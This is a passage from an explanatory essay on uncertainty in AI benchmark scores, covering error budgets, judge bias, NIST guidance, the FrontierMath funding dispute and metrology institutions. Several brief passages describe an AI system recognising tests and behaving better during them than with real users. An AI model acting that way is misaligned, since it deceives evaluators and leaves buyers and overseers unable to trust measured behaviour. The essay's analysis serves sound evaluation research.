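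| Combined | √9.26 | 3.0 | 9.26 |

The expanded uncertainty is about 6 points, so the evaluator can report 80% ± 6 points. Item sampling alone would give a margin of about 3.5 points.

The set-up figure is a Type B estimate. The evaluator has tried only one prompt and one piece of grading software, but judges from published comparisons that other reasonable choices would move the score by at most 3.5 points either way. If every shift in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation is 3.5/√3, or about 2.0 points.

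The audit's error rate of 3% for wrong keys has a standard uncertainty of 1.2 points. The system gets about 80% on questions with correct keys and is assumed to match a wrong key 10% of the time, so each extra point of wrong keys lowers the score by about 0.7 points, which is the size of *c*<sub>i</sub>. The contribution from wrong keys is therefore 0.7 × 1.2, or roughly 0.9 points.

The estimate from repeated runs is the easiest of these to make, but it can also be wrong. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent each request to a panel of AI judges three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats returned a copy of the earlier reply, because the service relaying the requests had cached it. The judges looked perfectly consistent until Anand noticed that the replies had the same identifiers.

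### A claim about these questions only

An evaluator who only wants to say how the system does on these 500 questions can leave out item sampling. That lowers the combined uncertainty to √6.06, or 2.5 points, and the expanded uncertainty to about 5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where the candidate only has to know those questions. A company checking a fixed list of tasks after a software update is in a similar position. Most people who read a chemistry score want to know about chemistry questions in general, so they need the larger margin that includes item sampling.

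Wang also shows that the usual formula for item sampling already includes run-to-run variation when each question gets one attempt. In the example, the choice of questions alone therefore contributes √(3.20 − 0.25), or 1.7 points. Counting the 0.5 points of run-to-run variation twice makes no visible difference here, but it would matter for a system whose answers change a lot between runs.

The relative size of the two effects depends on the test. On the *Watson & Holmes* benchmark, which has only 37 questions, the standard deviation is 0.08 between runs and 0.17 in total (*Watson & Holmes*, 2026). The choice of questions therefore contributes a standard deviation of about 0.15 and accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total variance.

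### Comparing two systems

Two systems that take the same test share many of their errors. These cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, because one *c*<sub>i</sub> is −1, so the correlation term reduces the uncertainty of the difference. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions is about the same as that of one model's score. In the example, that is 1.8 points. It would be 1.8 × √2, or 2.5 points, if the systems had answered different questions.

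On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models scoring near 50% would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the evaluator treated their scores as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging several attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

When two systems are compared, errors from the set-up cancel only if the set-up suits both equally. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed results from 17 models and six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents. A harness is the program that gives an agent its instructions and tools. Some harnesses suited some models better than others, and this effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's margins of error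 include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the margins also include variation from the harness and the choice of tasks, the intervals of all 16 pairs overlap.

Correlation can also increase the combined uncertainty. If the errors in the key and judge corrections always shifted the score in the same direction, perhaps because the same chemists had checked both, the second sum would add 2 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.8. The combined uncertainty would rise from 3.0 to 3.3 points.

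### Which term to reduce first

Squaring makes the largest terms dominate, so the evaluator should start with the set-up. Eliminating run-to-run variation would leave the total at 3.0. Adding questions, the usual response to a wide margin, shrinks only one term.

| Change to the test | Combined uncertainty, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| 2,000 items instead of 500 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited items | 2.5 |
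| Average of four set-ups, same 500 items | 2.5 |
| Average of four set-ups, 2,000 items | 1.9 |

Running the 500 questions in four different set-ups halves the set-up term, which reduces the score's total uncertainty as much as an unlimited supply of new questions would. This requires 2,000 answers but no new questions. However, the four set-ups have to be substantially different, including in the program that extracts the final answer.

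Adding questions can make a report more misleading if its margin counts only item sampling. Given the other terms in this budget, a 95% margin of this kind would contain the true value about 75% of the time with 500 questions. With 10,000 questions, the margin shrinks to 0.8 points and would contain the true value only about 25% of the time. Messing found the same effect in data from Chatbot Arena. Intervals based on one AI judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time.

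The largest source of uncertainty varies so much between tests that evaluators can't take it from another budget. In Messing's analysis of the safety test AILuminate, differences between three AI judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. (MLCommons, which makes AILuminate, paid for the work.) On the multiple-choice test MMLU, which needs no judge, the questions accounted for about 80% and prompts for under 3%. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies everything at once. For AILuminate, using three judges and three prompts would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, would reduce the error little further.

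A pilot can also reveal a mistake, which should be fixed rather than counted in the budget. One of Messing's five MMLU prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many answers to run too long and get cut off. Messing dropped that prompt. Marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the share of variance from prompts to 70%.

Anand worked out the limit for tests that a single AI judge scores. If a judge likes some systems more than other judges do, and this preference has a standard deviation of σ<sub>sj</sub>, then even with unlimited questions the smallest difference the test can detect is

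1.96 × √(2σ<sub>sj</sub>²)

On four sets of questions, this limit was between 0.40 and 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median improvement in a sample of 60 published claims was 0.28. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, so the limits are larger than they would be with current models. But even with a panel of six current models, a single judge could not separate systems on MT-Bench to the usual standard of reliability, however many questions it graded. Asking the judge to choose the better of two answers almost removed this problem, but the system whose answer came first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

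Published papers rarely include enough information for readers to check any of this. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, only 46% to 67% reported any uncertainty, and fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

In February 2026 NIST published a report on the statistics of AI tests, numbered AI 800-3. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the test. These correspond to the margins of 5 and 6 points in the worked budget. They also propose a way to estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model gives the probability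 *p* of a correct answer as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

A system with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 38% chance with one of difficulty 2. The statistical model treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, and fitting it to many systems at once estimates how widely they vary. A system's generalized accuracy is its average chance of a correct answer over the whole curve.

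Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading models and three tests: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's summary shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The common method of averaging all the answers and dividing their standard deviation by √*n* gave margins that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Those margins were valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated attempts at each question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could therefore be told, correctly, that one model beat another on the test and still have no good reason to expect it to do better on new questions.

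The statistical model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the first, which consists of word problems about a table of penguins, the models tended to get each question consistently right or consistently wrong. On the second, which involves judging whether arguments are logically valid, they were more likely to change their answers between attempts. Adding questions would therefore help more on the first task, while averaging repeated attempts would help more on the second.

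The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions. The model gives each system a single ability, which poorly describes a system that is strong in physics and weak in chemistry. Generalized accuracy also assumes that the test's questions resemble a random sample of some larger population. Test makers seldom choose questions that way, and a test that kept only the questions earlier models got wrong is not a random sample. NIST recommends stating such assumptions and checking them where possible. The fitted difficulties can help with checking because an unexpectedly hard question may be faulty. They matched the question writers' own difficulty labels only weakly.

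The two components that NIST separates do not include the test set-up or errors in the answer key, which together make up more than half of the variance in the worked budget. An evaluator would have to estimate those separately and add them.

### What evaluators should report

NIST also released the first public draft of broader guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's practices one by one. Under the draft, evaluators should record their settings, quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. They should also consider reporting results for each question as well as the total. The draft lists publishing full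 transcripts as an emerging practice.

The draft names two sources of variation that add together, the randomness of a system's answers and the choice of test items. It also warns that prompt format and the test environment can change scores even if the statistical analysis doesn't account for them. An evaluator who included only the two named sources in the worked budget would account for little more than a third of the variance, so a report should discuss prompt format and the test environment in more than a footnote.

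Evaluators need two systems' results on each question, not just their totals, to calculate the uncertainty of the difference between their scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing these results should be the norm, and supports this with a collection of 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 test items. To address the objection that this would leak a sequestered test, an evaluator could publish right-or-wrong results under code numbers without the questions.

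AI 800-2 is still a draft, as far as is publicly known in early December 2026. Comments closed on 31 March, and the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in July still referred readers to the January version. NIST has meanwhile begun another document. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments by 22 February on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

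### What a budget leaves out

An uncertainty budget covers only what the evaluator chose to measure, which may be the wrong thing. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that omits coded hate speech, so its result is precise but incomplete. The Network warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. Even a well-chosen average can leave out what a user needs to know. The Princeton researchers describe two agents with the same accuracy, one of which always fails on the same tasks while the other fails unpredictably. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second.

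The second gap concerns AI output in the reference. The worked budget assumed that the system matches a wrong key 10% of the time. Suppose instead that nobody recorded who wrote the keys, that a closely related model wrote the faulty ones, and that the system repeats 80% of those mistakes. The same raw result would then mean that the system's true accuracy is at most about 76%, not 80%. The audit measures how many keys are wrong, but not how often the system makes the same mistakes. The evaluator could check the system's answers to the faulty questions, but an audit of 200 keys with a 3% error rate finds only about six.

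An AI system may also recognise a test and act more carefully than it does with ordinary users, a problem that doesn't arise when weighing flour. If it did so in every run and every laboratory, the results would agree and the budget would show nothing unusual.

### A bound or no number

Evaluators can sometimes deal with a gap by stating a bound. In the example, the evaluator doesn't know who wrote the keys, so the score could be up to 4 points too high. Because this error could only raise the score, the evaluator should leave it out of the square root and extend the interval downwards, from 74–86% to 70–86%. A buyer who needs 90% can still reject the system, and one who needs 65% can still accept it, even though neither knows where the keys came from. Without a published range, buyers would probably rely on the 80% score alone.

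The case for declining to give a bound is that a bound is only as good as the figures behind it. The 4 points depend on an audited error rate and on a guess about shared mistakes that research on related models makes plausible. No comparable evidence limits how differently a system might behave outside a test. If it refuses 490 of 500 harmful requests during an evaluation, its refusal rate with real users could be almost anything. A range such as 90–98% would be a guess that looks like a measurement, and other people would copy it without the doubts. A bound makes even less sense for a "safety" score whose measurand nobody has defined.

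Evaluators should therefore give a bound on the error when evidence from outside the test supports one. Otherwise, they should report only what they observed, such as that the system refused 490 of these 500 requests under these conditions. They can also name the evidence that would justify a wider claim. For refusals, that could be a human review of the system's responses in a random sample of real conversations.

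## Which institutions could hold the standards

Someone has to write test items, check the answer key, keep both secret and replace them when they leak, year after year. Physics, chemistry and medicine have institutions that do comparable work, some of them more than a century old. But these institutions were not designed to evaluate products that change every few months and whose makers stand to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the results.

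### How measurement is organised

*The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) describes a pyramid of institutions. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) and the BIPM are at the top, where they look after the international units and coordinate comparisons. National metrology institutes, grouped into regional organisations, come next and calibrate the standards of commercial laboratories, which serve industry.

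A British calibration certificate is of little use to an exporter if foreign customers reject it. Institutes from 38 countries and two international organisations therefore signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement in 1999, agreeing to accept one another's certificates. By January 2021 it covered institutes from 63 member states and 39 associates, according to AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*.

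The institutes check one another's measurement claims. Each one states what it can measure and how precisely, for example cadmium in food over a certain range with a certain uncertainty. BIPM's *RMO Toolbox* requires the institute to take part in comparisons, run an approved quality management system and let other institutes review the claim before it is accepted. Reviewers from the institute's own region go first, followed by those from other regions. BIPM then adds the claim to a public database, which also covers more than 1,500 comparisons.

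Most companies never deal with a national institute. They use a commercial laboratory that an accreditation body has inspected against ISO/IEC 17025, or buy reference materials from a producer that meets ISO 17034. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) works to make these inspections consistent between countries. To accredit a laboratory, inspectors judge its competence, so they don't have to repeat every measurement.

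Medicine also has the Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM), which BIPM, ILAC and the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry founded in 2002 in response to a European directive on diagnostic devices. It lists references but does not make them. Others nominate materials, methods and services, review teams check them against international standards, and an executive committee makes the final decision. Manufacturers of blood tests can then choose a reference from the public list. BIPM's *Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM)* (2022) counts 63 partner organisations from 23 countries.

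The list can include several methods for the same quantity, which lets laboratories check one against another. *Development of an isotope dilution gas chromatography − mass spectrometry* presents a new method from the CDC, the American public health agency, for measuring glucose in blood serum, and compares it with three listed methods of the same type. The new method was about as accurate as the others, with a bias of at most 0.79%. It takes one day, and two of the listed methods take longer.

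### The dispute over FrontierMath

These bodies mostly set standards for things whose makers cannot buy access to the reference. In January 2025, a developer's ability to buy such access led to a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

The non-profit Epoch AI commissioned the FrontierMath problems from more than 60 mathematicians. It told them to keep their work confidential and not to discuss problems by email, so many people assumed that no AI company would see the answers. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's own tests. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then complained that many contributors had not known about the funding. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*,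 covered the dispute for Fortune on 21 January.

Tamay Besiroglu replied for Epoch AI that the lack of transparency had been a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, but said it had verbally agreed not to train on them and had not seen a separate set. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the 25% score was genuine, but wrote that the separate set was still in development, so nobody outside OpenAI had yet verified the score.

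Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later described the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI was allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, but had told only some of them.

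There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But several commenters on the post pointed out that a company with the answers can gain an advantage even if it keeps a promise not to train on them, because it can test every experimental version of a model and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose it tries 20 equally good versions and luck moves each score independently by about 2 points. The top scorer will be almost 4 points above the average without being any better. Rivals who could not run the test themselves could not do this.

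The 50 held-back problems offer limited protection. If a model's true score is 25%, the standard uncertainty is about 6 points on those 50 problems and 3 points on the other 250. The two scores would have to differ by about 13 points before an outsider could be confident that access to the 250 had helped.

Epoch AI has since become much more open about its funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that grants provide most of its money, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and discloses that Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath in 2026. An update that June addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them, according to Epoch AI. Readers can now take these interests into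 account, though Epoch AI still has them.

Some tests need no secret answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026, using the Lean proof checker to determine whether they had settled them. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled 3% and the other four systems settled none. No funder could have had early access to an answer key, because there wasn't one. However, few subjects allow this kind of test, and a proof that becomes public can end up in the training data of later models.

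### How each design would work for AI

A body that holds references for AI has to be independent, and FrontierMath was weak on this. It also has to keep secrets, replace its items quickly, let outsiders challenge its decisions and find funding. The table shows how well the metrological designs meet all five requirements. It lists comparisons between institutes separately from the recognition of certificates, because the comparisons could work for AI without the recognition.

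| Design | Independence from developers | Secrecy | Renewal | Openness to challenge | Who pays | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National metrology institutes | Strong | Strong | Slow | Limited when data is secret | Mostly taxpayers | Carries over with changes |
| Comparisons between institutes | Strong | Weak if test items travel, good if frozen models do | Months to years | Strong | Each institute | Carries over |
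| Mutual recognition of certificates | Strong | Little needed | Slow | Strong | The institutes | Does not carry over yet |
| Accredited producers and laboratories | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Good under contract | Fast | Moderate | Customers | Carries over with changes |
| Joint committee with a public list | Depends on its members | Reviewers need some access | Moderate | Strong | Member bodies and sponsors | Carries over with changes |

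National institutes are well suited to holding secret test data because they have no AI products to sell. But their governments want domestic AI companies to succeed. NPL announced its new AI centre with the aim of giving Britain "a distinct competitive advantage", which could conflict with failing a British company's system. Review by foreign institutes would help guard against favouritism.

The institutes should also be selective. NPL thinks that others should probably handle routine approval of AI products, and that most metrology institutes lack expertise in AI's social effects. The institutes are better suited to references with a strong chain of evidence, such as medical scans with biopsy results, than to a general test of whether chatbots are safe.

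A national institute could afford to produce several sets of 1,000 questions a year. If specialists cost £100 an hour, and each question takes 45 minutes to write and 15 minutes for each of two people to answer, a set would take 1,250 hours and cost £125,000. Management and security would add to that, and scans with biopsies would cost far more. Institutes could also divide the subjects between them. Public producers of reference materials, including NIST and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, met in 2018 to share plans and look for joint projects (Emteborg, Florian and colleagues, 2018, *Cooperation in publicly funded reference material production*).

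Comparisons between laboratories carry over to AI because AI institutes already run them, through an international network that Britain now coordinates, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In a key comparison, one laboratory writes the protocol and sends an object for the others to measure, remeasuring it along the way to check that it hasn't changed. A frozen AI model is easier to send because its files stay identical. All participants then review the draft report, and a technical committee must approve it before publication. An AI comparison should keep these steps but finish within a few months, before the models become obsolete.

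Recognising foreign certificates is harder. An institute that can measure cadmium in liver this year can do so next year, because cadmium does not change, but an institute that measures one AI agent well may not measure the next one well. The Korean and Singaporean institutes got results 23 points apart for one of the agents they both tested. A government that agreed to recognise foreign certificates for AI agents would be accepting gaps of that size.

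The arrangement also takes a lot of work. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016) calls it a great success but reports that its 24,000 capability claims and almost 1,400 comparisons took up significant resources. The working group wanted the total effort to stay level or fall. Claims about AI tests would need far more frequent review than claims about weights, so recognition could start with something narrow, such as an institute's ability to run a fixed test on a frozen model.

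Accreditation would allow much faster renewal. Inspectors approve a producer's methods, so the producer can issue new test items every month without waiting for anyone to certify each batch. But a laboratory's customers choose and pay it, so a developer could take its business to whichever laboratory gives the best scores. To prevent this, developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign laboratories to them by lottery. Inspectors could also secretly include items with known answers, as the Joint Research Centre did with its hidden liver sample.

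A joint committee could start on a small budget because others would produce the reference tests. It would examine the evidence behind each test, publish its reasons and list the tests that meet its criteria. Each listing should expire after a year or so unless the test's producer shows that its items haven't leaked and still behave like real ones. People with a financial interest in a developer should not sit on the review teams.

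Such a committee would need written standards to judge against and demand for its work, both of which JCTLM had. Makers of blood tests needed recognised references to comply with European law, while AI developers can usually choose whichever tests make their models look best. NIST has an online catalogue of AI metrics and test methods that anyone can add to after a public review. It is more open than JCTLM's list, but NIST does not vouch for anything in it, so buyers still have to work out which tests are good.

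### What governments are building

China has the most ambitious plan. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) reported on 28 May that China's market regulator and economic planning agency had issued a guideline on AI metrology. Tang's *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (2026) reports that the guideline calls for datasets of the highest metrological grade, standard reference datasets and test datasets. The guideline also covers 14 sectors, including health care, manufacturing and transport.

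The three kinds of dataset could form a chain like the one behind a kitchen weight, although the published summaries don't explain how they would fit together. For example, a top-grade dataset might hold 500 lung scans with biopsy results. Radiologists who read 475 of them correctly would be 95% accurate, give or take 2 percentage points. They could then label 10,000 similar scans for a reference dataset, and its certificate could state that accuracy. Hospitals would check their own test data against the reference dataset.

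The British government has created a Centre for AI Measurement and awarded the contract to NPL without a competition. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) values the contract at £10.5 million before tax from April 2026 to March 2030, or about £2.6 million a year. According to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means*, the centre is part of an £11 million fund for AI assurance. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* gives the opening date as 10 November 2026 and describes plans for research, support for companies and coordination. The research will include how to define what a test measures and how to quantify its uncertainty.

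In the European Union, Article 15(2) of the AI Act only requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods where appropriate, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology institutes. *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a call for proposals from EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, says that standards for the technical side of AI testing are hard to write because there are no generally accepted measures of AI performance or data quality.

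EURAMET asked for a common way to assess the uncertainty of AI outputs, with at least three practical examples, and for test procedures that use standardised real-world data. It offered up to €2.6 million in EU funding for researchers, but not equipment, on a project of up to three years. Earlier European projects have studied AI that detects irregular heartbeats, reads mammograms or classifies pollen. These are sensible places to begin because doctors and botanists can establish many of the correct answers without AI.

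| Place | In place by early December 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| China | A guideline | Three grades of dataset, development centres and pilot projects |
| Britain | A centre with funding until 2030 | Research on test methods and support for companies |
| European Union | A legal provision and research projects | A common method for uncertainty and standardised test procedures |
| United States | NIST's first three sequestered tasks | Hundreds of such tests |

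Only the American entry includes secret test data that a public institute has announced and used, and NIST has not certified those data as a metrological reference. Plans elsewhere may produce better references, especially if they start with fields where the correct answers are well established.

### The case against copying metrology

A sceptic could accept all this and still think metrology is the wrong model. Reasoning and honesty have no unit that means the same everywhere, as the kilogram does. A ten-point gain on one test has no fixed relation to a ten-point gain on another.

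AI also changes too quickly for careful certification. Suppose leading systems take 18 months to go from 20% to 95% on a new test, and certifying the test takes 12 months. Buyers could then use the certified test to compare the best systems for only six months.

Developers also respond to being measured, unlike physical objects. If a government adopts a test, companies will train their models to do well on it, and the score may rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Even metrologists react to targets. The CIPM working group had to tell institutes not to split their capabilities artificially into more entries, and not to treat the number of entries as a sign of success.

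Official status could keep a poor measure in use. OpenAI could withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as soon as its auditors found too many faults. A regulator that had written the same test into its rules would have to hold a consultation and amend the rules, while companies that had spent money on passing the test objected. Metrologists defined the kilogram by a metal cylinder from 1889 until 2019, although they had known for decades that its mass was drifting relative to its copies.

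Metrology doesn't always need a natural unit, as octane numbers show, and this answers much of the first objection. *Nanoscale reference and test materials for the validation of characterization methods* notes that a chain of traceability can end in a measurement procedure or a measurement standard. According to *Certified Reference Materials and their need for the diagnosis of autoimmune diseases*, the Joint Research Centre has certified materials for their catalytic activity and DNA sequence. Catalytic activity, the rate at which an enzyme drives a chemical reaction, depends on temperature and acidity, so laboratories get comparable results only if they agree on these conditions. A DNA sequence, like the answers in most answer keys, is not a quantity.

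Food authentication is even closer to the problem of synthetic data. To check whether honey is genuine, a laboratory can collect honeys of known origin, measure how much they vary and see whether a new sample falls within that range. *Reference materials for food authentication* describes this natural variation as a kind of scale. The work is expensive and depends on producers and authorities who can document where the samples came from. Evaluators could use texts of known human origin to set a range for human writing.

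Accreditation partly addresses the objection about speed. But a method that works for multiple-choice questions may not work for agents that run for days, and nobody can approve a method for testing abilities that systems don't have yet.

Food testing also shows how hard it is to stop people from gaming a test. Laboratories used to estimate the protein in milk by measuring its nitrogen and multiplying by 6.38. In China in 2008, suppliers were found to have watered down milk and added melamine, a toxic chemical that is two-thirds nitrogen, so each gram registered as more than 4 grams of protein. Testing for melamine stops that method of cheating but not new ones. Secret test items and frequent renewal give AI evaluators some protection against developers who train for a test, but none against a system that recognises tests in general and behaves better during them. Detecting such a system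 would require evidence from real use.

Institutions can partly choose how entrenched a standard becomes. They can put expiry dates on certificates and refuse to list a technically sound reference that might do harm. When producers nominated new reference materials for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation in the blood, JCTLM (2023) found the materials thoroughly characterised but was worried about the effect on laboratories, and it held a workshop on the question. Before listing a test, a committee for AI could likewise ask how developers and buyers would use it. The committee would also need the authority to remove tests that governments and companies already rely on, even though these are the hardest to remove.

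Measurement conventions work best when their results can be checked against something independent, as octane numbers can be checked against engine knock. Metrology can therefore help with AI systems that read scans, identify pollen or calculate doses. For general intelligence or safety, institutions could agree on a procedure and repeat it accurately without finding out whether it was the right one.
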